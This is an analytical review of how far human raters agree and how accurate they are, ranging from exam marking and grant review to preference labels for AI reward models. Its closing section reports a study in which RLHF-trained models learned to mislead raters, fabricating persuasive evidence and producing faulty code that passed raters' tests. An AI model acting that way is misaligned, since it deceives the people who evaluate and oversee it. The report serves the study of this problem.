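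The true gap is probably larger, because Holmes and colleagues excluded examiners whose marking was rated as problematic after principal examiners reviewed a sample of it. Of the 24 excluded examiners, 21 had marked English papers and none had marked mathematics, so the exclusions removed the most disagreement from the subjects where examiners disagreed most.

#### Many small questions or a few long ones

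The structure of the papers may account for much of the gap. Holmes and colleagues found that the spread of marks on a question was generally proportional to the marks available. Suppose the standard deviation is always 20% of the marks available and the errors on different questions are independent. On a paper of fifty two-mark questions, the error on each question has a standard deviation of 0.4 marks, and the total has one of 0.4 × √50, or 2.8 marks. On a paper of two 50-mark essays, the error on each essay has a standard deviation of 10 marks, and the total has one of 10 × √2, or 14.1 marks. These figures are close to the real ones for mathematics and history, even though the calculation assumes that examiners are equally inconsistent on every question, relative to the marks available.

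Errors on different questions do seem to be largely independent. When Holmes and colleagues simulated having a different examiner mark each question, so that no one's harshness could affect a whole script, the spread fell by only about 10%. An examiner's general severity therefore explains little of the variation, unlike in the psychiatrists' ratings of boundaries.

A mathematics exam gains reliability from being marked in small parts, as a summary does when raters score it clause by clause. This is still relevant to open-ended work, because an examiner can give a mark for each step of a calculation but cannot easily divide an argument about the causes of a war in the same way.

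Seniority helped only a little. Team leaders' marks differed from the principal examiner's by 6.6% of the total on average, compared with 7.4% for ordinary examiners.

#### From marks to grades

Ofqual also has data from real marking. Senior examiners mark some scripts in advance, and exam boards add these to each examiner's workload without identifying them. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira used 16.4 million checks, nearly all of this kind, to estimate the probability that a student receives the grade that the senior examiners' marks would have produced. The probability was 0.96 for one mathematics qualification and 0.52 for one in English language and literature. It was above 0.95 for every qualification when a grade one step higher or lower also counted.

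In *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, Sherwood read average figures for other subjects off Ofqual's chart, about 74% for economics and 56% for history. He calls the remaining grades wrong but accepts that careless marking is rare. In his example, a script might deserve 53, 54 or 55 marks and the higher grade starts at 55, so two examiners could award different grades without either making a mistake.

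Rhead and colleagues also accept that an answer may have more than one legitimate mark, but the exam boards' systems record only one. Their figures therefore measure how often examiners match a senior colleague, and would be higher if every defensible mark counted. This makes little difference in mathematics, where the senior examiner's mark can be checked, but it matters more in English, where that mark is another expert's judgment, treated as final.

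### Grant applications and conference papers

Reviewers of grant applications are usually established scientists assessing work near their own field. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications using a procedure that closely imitated the one at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). An application's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

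*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement before and after panel discussion. Before discussion, Krippendorff's alpha between individual reviewers was 0.084. Afterward, it was 0.665 within panels but −0.052 between them, so the members of each panel had reached a common view that other panels did not share. This is the false consensus that Jafari and colleagues fear, and it shows that high agreement after discussion is no evidence that another group would reach the same decision.

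Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes the research team as finding that individual reviewers were "internally consistent" but differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score, so two reviewers could list the same faults and still give different scores.

The applications in this experiment were unusually similar in quality. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, the NIH had eventually funded all of them, some immediately and others after revision. The narrow range lowers alpha, so 0.084 underestimates how much reviewers would agree on a normal mix of strong and weak applications.

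#### Nearly 135,000 reviews

In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) had a more typical mixture. They collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and analysed about 89,000 of them, from applications with at least two comparable reviews. The ICC for a single reviewer ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. It was 0.50 to 0.65 for the average of the three to five reviewers an application usually received. By the Spearman-Brown formula, funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

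These values are close to those for the psychiatrists, whose ICCs averaged 0.21 over the eight factors. Both groups were predicting later events from a piece of text, and that similarity may matter more than the differences between the professions.

Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject gave scores about 15% further from an application's average than general panel members did, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Reviewers with more responsibility for examining an application in depth disagreed about 6% less. Both effects are small, at less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, and the funders did not assign reviewers at random.

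*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports a similar result. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether poorer applications deserved funding 81% to 82% of the time, but only 33% to 35% of the time for the top-scoring ones. These rates were almost the same for pairs with more and less expertise.

The academic field also affected disagreement less than in school exams. Disagreement was highest in the humanities and lowest in mathematics and the natural sciences, but the gap was only 13% of the average disagreement. In exams, the spread of marks was several times larger in history than in mathematics. A likely reason is that markers can check the answers in a mathematics exam, whereas a proposal for mathematics research is a plan that nobody can check by calculation.

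#### Close scores and reliable scores

Some studies of grant review have found better agreement. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, analysed 24,897 proposals to a European Union research programme, each with three reviewers. A typical score differed from the proposal's average by 5.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100, which Pina and colleagues describe as good agreement.

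Reviewers' scores can be close without being reliable. Among the Norwegian funders, reviewers for the Foundation Dam differed from the average by 0.54 points, compared with one point for the Kavli Trust. But the ICC was lower at the Foundation Dam, at 0.18 against 0.26, because the scores there were much less spread out. The European result does not contradict the Norwegian one, because if most European proposals scored between 80 and 95, a deviation of 5.4 points would be enough to change the order of many of them.

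#### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, measured the consistency of their final decisions by sending about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about 26% of these papers. Because fewer than a quarter of papers were accepted, committees choosing at random would have disagreed on only about 35%. Corrected for chance, agreement was about 0.26. More than half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other.

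In 2021 the organisers repeated the experiment with more papers. The committees disagreed on about 23% of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have changed with a different committee. Each decision combined several reviews and a discussion, so agreement between two individual reviewers may have been lower.

### Creative work and the reliability of averages

Creative work seems likely to be the hardest kind to judge reliably, and individual judgments of it do vary widely. In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) asked raters to judge the advice that models gave on very short stories. The researchers had damaged some of the stories by deleting a sentence, swapping two sentences or translating the text back and forth. Three raters judged each of 1,920 pieces of advice. Alpha was 0.95 on whether the advice was praise or criticism, which raters could tell by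 reading it. It was 0.40 on whether following the advice would improve the story and 0.33 on whether the advice had identified the story's biggest problem. When a model said that a story was perfect, alpha on whether the model was right was 0.15.

Training helps to some extent. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (Globerson, Keeling and colleagues, 2026), two education specialists rated how well people handled conflict and managed a project in group conversations. After several rounds of calibration, their agreement reached kappas of 0.45 to 0.64.

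Psychologists who study creativity nevertheless report high reliability. In the early 1980s Teresa Amabile developed the consensual assessment technique, in which people who know a field rate a set of works for creativity. The judges work separately, without a definition of creativity or training in applying one, and compare the works with one another instead of with an outside standard. Panels using this method often reach reliabilities of 0.8 or more.

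That figure describes the panel's average. The Spearman-Brown formula can be run backwards to find the reliability of one judge:

r = R / (k − (k − 1)·R)

where R is the reliability of the panel and k is the number of judges. If ten judges have a reliability of 0.8 together, each has a reliability of 0.8 / (10 − 7.2), or 0.29. This is the same as for a single reviewer at the most consistent Norwegian funder. Judges of creativity are therefore not unusually consistent, but studies of creativity use larger panels and report the average.

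The high agreement within panels still shows that experts share some sense of which works are more creative, whether they are recognizing quality or following a common fashion.

Adding up many judgments of one person's work has a similar effect. Globerson and colleagues also had 280 high-school students design a news segment based on a short story. Trained experts and an AI model scored each part of the work from 0 to 2. On 180 submissions not used to tune the model, kappa between the model and the experts was 0.66 for single items, while their total scores had a correlation of 0.88.

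#### Comparing essays in pairs

Comparative judgment applies the same principle to essays. A judge reads two scripts and picks the better one, without a mark scheme. After many judges have compared many pairs, a Bradley-Terry-type statistical model turns their choices into a score for each script. AQA, one of England's exam boards, says in *Comparative Judgement* that the method's biggest advantage is that many examiners judge each student's work many times. In *Could comparative judgement replace traditional exam marking?*, AQA accepts that enough judges making enough comparisons can produce a highly reliable ranking.

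This is compatible with weak agreement on single pairs. Suppose the scripts' true quality has a standard deviation of one point on the Bradley-Terry scale. Two judges comparing the same random pair will then agree about 63% of the time, no better than ordinary raters of chatbot replies. Each comparison provides information of P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the first script wins, and this averages about 0.18 over such pairs. After 20 comparisons, a script's score has an error variance of about 1 / (20 × 0.18), or 0.28, and a reliability of 1 / 1.28, or 0.78. After 50 comparisons, the reliability is 0.90.

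The drawback of comparative judgment is that it requires many judgments. No More Marking, a company that sells comparative judgment to schools, says independent research has found the method as reliable as double marking and much quicker. Double marking uses only two markers per script, so this claim is more modest than it may seem. It suggests that comparative judgment helps mainly by making it practical to collect many opinions of each essay, rather than by improving agreement between judges.

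#### Adaptive pairing

The usual measure for comparative judgment is scale separation reliability, the share of the variance in the scripts' estimated scores that is not estimation error. It is trustworthy if scripts are paired at random. Some systems instead pair scripts that seem similar in quality, because close comparisons are more informative, but this adaptive pairing can greatly inflate the measure.

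If judges decided every comparison by coin toss, some scripts would win their first few by luck. With random pairing, these scripts would then meet average opponents, win half of their later comparisons and fall back towards the middle of the ranking. With adaptive pairing, they would meet other early winners. They would still win half the time, but against opponents with high estimated scores, so their own high scores would appear to be confirmed. Few later comparisons would test whether the early winners were better than the early losers.

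A rough calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose judges decide every comparison by coin toss, and each script is compared with five randomly chosen scripts, then with fifteen that have similar scores. Each comparison has statistical information of 0.25, so luck in the first five gives the scores a variance of about 1 / (5 × 0.25), or 0.8. If the software treats all 20 comparisons as equally good evidence of a script's position, it calculates an error variance of about 1 / (20 × 0.25), or 0.2. The reported reliability is then 1 − 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.75, although the scores contain no information about the scripts.

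A better check is to split the judges randomly into two groups, have each group compare the scripts separately, and correlate the two sets of scores. The two rankings will be similar if the judges share a sense of quality, but would be unrelated if the judges chose at random, even if the software reported high reliability for each group.

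## Repeat ratings and studies of why raters disagree

Raters may disagree because they have no stable view of the answers and choose almost arbitrarily. They may interpret the criterion differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean comforting. Or they may interpret it the same way but have different, stable preferences.

Asking a rater the same question twice can show that their view is unstable, but not that they interpret the criterion differently from other raters. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will keep choosing the more informative answer, and will look as consistent as someone with a settled preference for detail. To tell them apart, a developer could define the criterion more precisely and see whether the raters then agree more.

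| | Unstable view | Different reading of the criterion | Settled preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same rater judges again | Often a different answer | The same answer | The same answer |
| Raters receive a precise definition | Probably little change | They converge | They still disagree |

### How often people repeat their own judgments

Few preference datasets include repeat ratings. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both answers, but it had personal details about the user for only one of them. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had originally called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly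 better".

A repeat rate of 68% seems low, given that these participants were judging for themselves rather than guessing what another user would want, and that the researchers had picked pairs whose answers differed substantially. However, switching to "about the same" counted as a change of mind, and participants gave that answer to about 18% of all pairs. Someone who gave it that often and otherwise chose at random would repeat their original preference only 41% of the time, so even slight preferences were probably not pure guesses. With only ten participants, the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

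The study's reward model predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences, close to the 74% that participants repeated, but a model's accuracy can exceed the repeat rate. Ignoring ties, a person who repeats 74% of their choices gives their usual answer about 85% of the time, so a model that knew everyone's usual answer could reach about 85%.

Repeat ratings can look stable or unstable depending on how researchers describe them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored pairs of responses for similarity on a five-point scale, then later rescored some pairs with the order reversed. No score moved by more than one point, which the paper calls high stability.

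Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts who had scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. The experts rescored some of the proposals about three months later. Again no score moved by more than one point, but Lin and colleagues call the result unstable because only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose and 25% fell. They do not report how many scores they compared. All three percentages are multiples of one eighth, so there may have been as few as eight scores, which makes the result weak evidence about how much experts change their minds.

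### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research to argue that developers should check whether raters have preferences at all before deciding how to combine those preferences. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered anyway. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct preferences when someone asks, using whatever considerations stand out then. In one classic experiment, people chose option A over option B but gave B the higher rating on a numerical scale.

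Ghafouri and colleagues divide raters' responses into four categories.

| Category | Meaning | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but answers because the task requires it | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot, and it changes with wording or context | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
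| Measurement artifact | The response comes from a fault in the process, such as a misunderstood task | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, though it may still be weak | Train on it, and represent differences between people |

They accept that a constructed preference can still carry information. If a rater chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. But a single label looks the same in all four categories.

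#### Identical answers in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues first looked for repeat ratings in the data from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which came from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Participants talked with language models and scored the answers from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical items where the same person had scored both. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs, or 20%.

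In 44 of those pairs, the prompt, answer and model were the same, but the scores differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored the same accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching at 89 and 15, so raters can be inconsistent even when an answer is easy to check.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but weakly formed preference. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were non-attitudes. This pattern partly results from their method, because they used the type of content to classify cases, though they see it as support for their categories. They also examined only cases in which the scores differed by 15 points, so 57% is the share of non-attitudes among inconsistent ratings, not among all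 ratings.

Some of these repeat ratings may have been made at the same time. After the opening exchange, PRISM showed participants two answers from the same model together, and a model can easily produce the same short greeting twice. A participant who scored identical texts differently on one screen was probably careless or confused about the task, and had not changed their mind over time.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 20%. The 56% is much closer to the 55% in one of their robustness checks, which used about 44,000 pairs and seems to have matched the prompts but not the answers. PRISM participants scored up to four different answers to their opening prompt, so a gap of 15 points in that larger set may only mean that one answer was better than another.

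#### Similar requests in PluriHarms

The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). Nobody scored a request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues instead compared scores for seven pairs of similar requests.

They considered three of the pairs equivalent in meaning. People's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version. In each of the other four pairs, one request should have seemed more harmful than the other, but people scored it more than 15 points lower in 7.9% of cases.

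The raters' average scores for the two reactor requests were 80 and 65. Random inconsistency would not move the average by 15 points, so raters must have responded in a similar way to something in the wording. Ghafouri and colleagues regard this as sensitivity to superficial features, but a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and some raters may have thought that these two differed in substance.

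The pair of equivalent requests about the education of Goldman Sachs executives had the fewest large differences in scores. Both versions averaged 6.2, and only 5% of people scored them more than 30 points apart, compared with 22% for two requests about finding weaknesses in software and 24% for the reactor requests. People were thus more consistent about plainly harmless requests than about requests that called for more judgment.

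### The effect of removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent raters flips the majority's harm label for 18.6% of requests and shifts mean ratings by more than 13 points, but their detailed results suggest both effects are smaller.

PluriHarms divided its raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. The more consistent half rated harm 13.19 points higher on average. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by half that difference, or about 6.6 points.

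To measure the effect on labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each request was harmful, with 50 as the cutoff. Compared with votes drawn from all the raters, votes from only the consistent half changed the label for 17 of the 150 requests, or 11.3%, and votes from only the inconsistent half changed it for 11. The published figure probably comes from adding these to get 28, or 18.7%, but only the 11.3% measures the effect of removing inconsistent raters.

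Even that figure needs to be compared with one from randomly chosen halves of the raters, because Li and colleagues deliberately included many borderline requests. When a vote is close, a small change in the choice of raters can flip it.

#### A measure that penalises lenient raters

A larger problem is that the filter did not use repeat ratings. For each rater, Ghafouri and colleagues measured the variance of scores across different requests on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm. They divided this by the variance expected in a random set of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the scores within a theme vary as much as the rater's scores in general. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret a high ratio as a sign of unstable preferences.

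But requests within a theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and a careful rater should score them differently. The measure can also penalise a rater for being lenient. Suppose five requests on one theme range from moderately to severely harmful, and five other requests are harmless.

- A strict rater gives 100 to all five requests on the theme and 0 to the others. The scores within the theme do not vary, so the ratio is 0.
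- A lenient rater gives 100 to the two worst requests and 0 to the other eight. The scores within the theme vary more than those in a random set of five, and the ratio is about 1.7.

Even if each rater gave the same scores again a month later, the filter would still remove the lenient one. The average harm rating would then rise, although neither rater had made an error.

A rater's inconsistency had a strong negative correlation (−0.65) with their average harm rating. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as evidence that unstable raters are more permissive, but some or all of it could equally arise because this measure of instability gives permissive raters higher scores. The filter may therefore bias the results towards strict judgments by excluding permissive raters. It would probably not exclude any one demographic group, since age, education, politics and similar traits barely predicted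 the ratio.

True repeats would avoid this problem. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each rater 5% to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. Estimating an individual rater's consistency requires 15 to 20 repeats. They say it is still unknown whether filtering by their measures would produce better reward models.

Other results from PluriHarms suggest that some of the disagreement reflects stable views. Li and colleagues gave a language model 100 of a person's ratings and asked it to predict that person's other 50. Its average error was about 20 points, compared with 25 points when it received the group's average ratings instead. If people had no stable views, their own ratings should not have been more useful than the group's. But part of the improvement may come from the model learning how strict or lenient someone is in general, which is a less specific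 preference than a view about a particular harm.

### What raters disagree about

Researchers can also look for the cause of a disagreement by reading the disputed answers. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets of mostly real requests to chatbots. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer separately, and Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from the difference in scores.

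A pair counted as diverging if raters preferred different answers and at least one preference was strong. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Raters had strong preferences in opposite directions on 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

The 39% figure does not by itself show that people have different tastes. If four raters each independently picked the better answer 75.5% of the time, they would all agree on only 33% of pairs. Raters strongly preferring opposite answers is better evidence that they value different things, although one of them may have missed a serious error.

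Zhang and colleagues developed a list of causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset, with a kappa of just under 0.6. A pair could have several causes, and the table gives the main ones.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
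| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests influenced more than 75% of disagreements, and that most disagreement reflects individual preferences instead of raters' mistakes. The data only partly support this. The researchers inferred the causes from the answers, without asking the original raters. Two answers often differ in length, so a length difference on a disputed pair does not show that length caused the dispute. The researchers would need to know how often length also differs on pairs where raters agree. The datasets also lack repeat ratings, so it is unclear whether a rater who preferred the shorter answer would choose it again.

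#### Plain labelling mistakes

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) found more mistakes, but they began with a different kind of disagreement, between the human labels in Anthropic's 2022 dataset of chatbot replies and the preferences of eight reward models. All eight models contradicted the human label on 7.1% of pairs, and five to seven did so on another 18.7%.

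Yeh and colleagues looked for the cause of the problem in three groups of pairs. Three people then judged 160 pairs again and explained their choices. They could also rate both replies good or both bad.

| Cause | All eight models and most of the new raters contradict the label | Most of the new raters call both replies bad | The new raters disagree with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain labelling mistake | 64% | 0% | 2% |
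| Highly subjective request | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both replies harmful, false or irrelevant | 18% | 75% | 4% |

In one case, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities. The original rater made a plain mistake by preferring a reply that suggested board games again over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking.

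The two studies are compatible. Yeh and colleagues found many mistakes among labels that eight models and most new raters rejected, where mistakes should be easiest to find. They found almost none among pairs that divided the new raters, and Zhang and colleagues concluded much the same about their own disputed pairs. The group with many mistakes is small. If 64% of the labels that all eight models contradict are mistakes, those mistakes make up about 4.5% of the dataset, although other groups will contain mistakes too.

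The 2% figure probably understates carelessness in ordinary preference data. The new raters belonged to the research team's laboratory, knew the dataset well and had to explain each choice. Crowdworkers who only click on an answer have less reason to read closely.

Some of the other disagreement came from the rating form. In a typical dispute over thresholds, one rater said both replies were bad while another thought one was slightly better. If the form had forced a choice, both might have picked the same reply.

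Differences in how raters interpret the criteria are harder to distinguish from differences in what they prefer. In one example, a user asked for software to read books aloud. One reply asked about the user's budget, and the other immediately recommended programs. Two raters might disagree about which is better because they interpret "helpful" differently or because they want different things from an assistant. A developer can test this by telling raters whether to reward clarifying questions. If the raters then agree, the original instructions caused the disagreement, but the new ones also favor one kind of reply over the other, even for users who would have preferred the other.

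### Experts' stated criteria

Asking raters how they judge could also show whether they interpret a criterion differently, but their explanations may not match how they judge in practice. Lin and colleagues asked their nine experts to describe their backgrounds, their criteria for each quality and the reasons for their scores on some example proposals. The researchers then used these answers to adapt a language model to predict each expert's scores.

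Given only each expert's background, the model predicted between 20% and 39% of that expert's scores exactly. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts and raised it for one, with an average drop of about 3 percentage points. When the model was also given the experts' reasoning, the average drop was about 5 points.

Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. They also note that the experts described their criteria after scoring, so some descriptions may be rationalisations. The same risk applies to the psychiatrists' interviews.

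The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations from a failure of the model. The researchers used a small model and an editing method designed mainly for changing facts. Giving the model another expert's criteria would be a useful check. If accuracy fell by the same amount, the extra text would be the likely cause, and the result would be weak evidence about the experts.

The model's average accuracy also varied by quality, from 36% for technical validity to only 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues attribute this to how much outside knowledge and personal judgment each quality requires. But even on a ten-point scale, random guesses would be right 10% of the time, so 4% suggests that the model consistently used the wrong part of the scale. That could happen even if the experts' judgments were perfectly stable.

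### How reward models treat contested pairs

A majority label does not show how divided the raters were. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could still identify the pairs that raters disagreed on. They trained models on majority labels and on all the individual labels, and also tested two large existing reward models.

The models favoured one answer almost as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed on a winner. One model, trained on majority scores from HelpSteer2, scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner and 1.22 points apart when they disagreed. The gap was 1.34 when raters had strong preferences in opposite directions, but only 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. The model's scores therefore partly reflected when answers were similar in quality, but treated strongly contested pairs more like clear wins.

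An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, so it cannot distinguish an answer that everyone finds mediocre from one that some people love and others hate. Zhang and colleagues built distributional reward models, which also predict how much people's opinions will vary. One version gives each answer a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ. The difference between two answers then has a mean of μ_A − μ_B and a variance of

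σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where ρ is the correlation between the two scores. During training, a difference of less than 0.5 points in either direction counts as a tie, and a difference of at least 1.5 counts as a strong preference.

Suppose two answers have the same mean. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that about 90% of raters will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will, while 23% will strongly prefer A and 23% B. A Bradley-Terry model would give A a 50% chance of winning in both cases.

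The table shows how often each model predicted raters' choices and how well it identified contested pairs. The detection score is the probability that the model ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random pair that raters agreed on, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
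| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution over five scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Modelling the spread of opinion improved detection of disagreement, and the version with a mean and standard deviation did so without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Detection was still modest, and training required several labels for each pair, which many preference datasets lack. The models also predict only that people will disagree, not whether the cause is taste, an unclear request or an error that some raters missed.

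LLM judges have a similar weakness. One judge that Zhang and colleagues tested declared a winner for 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which raters disagreed and 73% of those on which they agreed. When raters disagreed about whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge chose the compliant answer in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. With this judge, a cautious model would therefore lose many comparisons on which people were divided.

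## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Repeat ratings and interviews cannot reveal a mistake that nearly all raters make. To find one, experimenters need raters to judge outputs already known to be correct or incorrect. Most labelling projects have no such outputs. According to *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), many teams treat agreement among raters as a substitute for correctness, partly because they can calculate it without knowing the right answers.

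People can do well on these tests. Krishna and colleagues' raters correctly judged 93% of the time whether a single clause contained an inserted error. The experiments below are harder because the text is persuasive, time is short, or raters cannot look anything up.

### Confident wording and factual errors

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied which faults a single quality score reflects. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 by their own criteria. Another group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error.

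Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source material lowered it much less. Raters also agreed more on refusals (Gwet's AC1 of 0.94) than on factual errors (0.64), since factual errors take more work to find. This lower agreement may partly explain why factual errors had less effect on the score. If raters often mark factual errors wrongly, the marks will predict the overall score poorly, even if the people giving the scores care about accuracy.

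As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a text beside a request it had not been written for. Raters scored the misplaced text lower more than 97% of the time. They also marked more factual errors in these texts, even though the mismatch did not affect whether statements were true and the instructions told raters to judge facts in absolute terms. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general impression first and let it influence each specific judgment. If so, some of the high agreement on narrow questions may come from a shared overall impression.

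#### Cautious and assertive versions

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to tell the models to write either cautiously or authoritatively, and in either simple or technical language. Because tone might change how many errors a text contains, they labelled 300 examples for each type of error themselves and used those labels as the answer key.

Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did. The gap was wider for assertive texts and narrower for cautious ones. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts written without special instructions, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

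Technical language did not mislead raters in the same way. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the more complex texts, and crowdworkers' estimates hardly changed with complexity. The researchers made the answer key themselves, knowing what they were testing, and they accept that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

Overall quality scores correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). Good answers may sound more confident, so these correlations do not prove that tone raised the scores. They do suggest that training on such scores could make models more assertive, and Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that it does. At the same rated quality, Meta's Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command. But Cohere had also trained Command on preference scores, by a different method, so the comparison does not include a model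 trained without human feedback.

Tone is one of several shortcuts raters use. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, which can hide factual errors. Preferring a longer answer can be reasonable, since it may contain more of what the reader wanted, but it is a mistake when raters take length as a sign that the content is true.

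### Three minutes to check an answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks with answer keys to test whether training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder to catch.

- **Question answering.** 35 people hired through a freelance marketplace saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a question with two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Reading the whole passage at 250 words a minute would take about 15.
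- **Programming.** Ten students who knew the programming language Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could run it on test cases of their own.

Both groups earned more for correct decisions. They judged answers from the same model before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which. For question answering, Wen and colleagues ran the training twice, once with a reward model built from judgments of similar arguments ("task-specific") and once with one built from general chatbot preferences. For programming, the training rewarded the model for passing the two simplest test cases, which imitated how students had checked programs in a pilot study.

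| Training | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The model's answers were hardly more correct after training, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. On the questions, the raters had also become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Greater generosity towards every answer could explain the rise in the last column, but not the rise in the raters' error rate. The model was right about half the time, so extra generosity would have added about as many correct verdicts as it removed.

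With the task-specific reward, raters chose the wrong one of two answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. At that error rate, a majority vote would probably have been wrong even more often.

Differences in the text, not carelessness, explain the change. The question-answering raters used the full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540). The trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass all three to five tests that a student wrote. In one example, the earlier program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the student's first test, while the later program passed only 26.8% of the official tests but all of the student's.

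#### Agreement without accuracy

In the programming data, the raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with one another, but only 0.49 with the official tests. If the correctness of each program were the only reason two raters agreed, the correlation between their verdicts would be 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24, so most of their agreement must have had another source.

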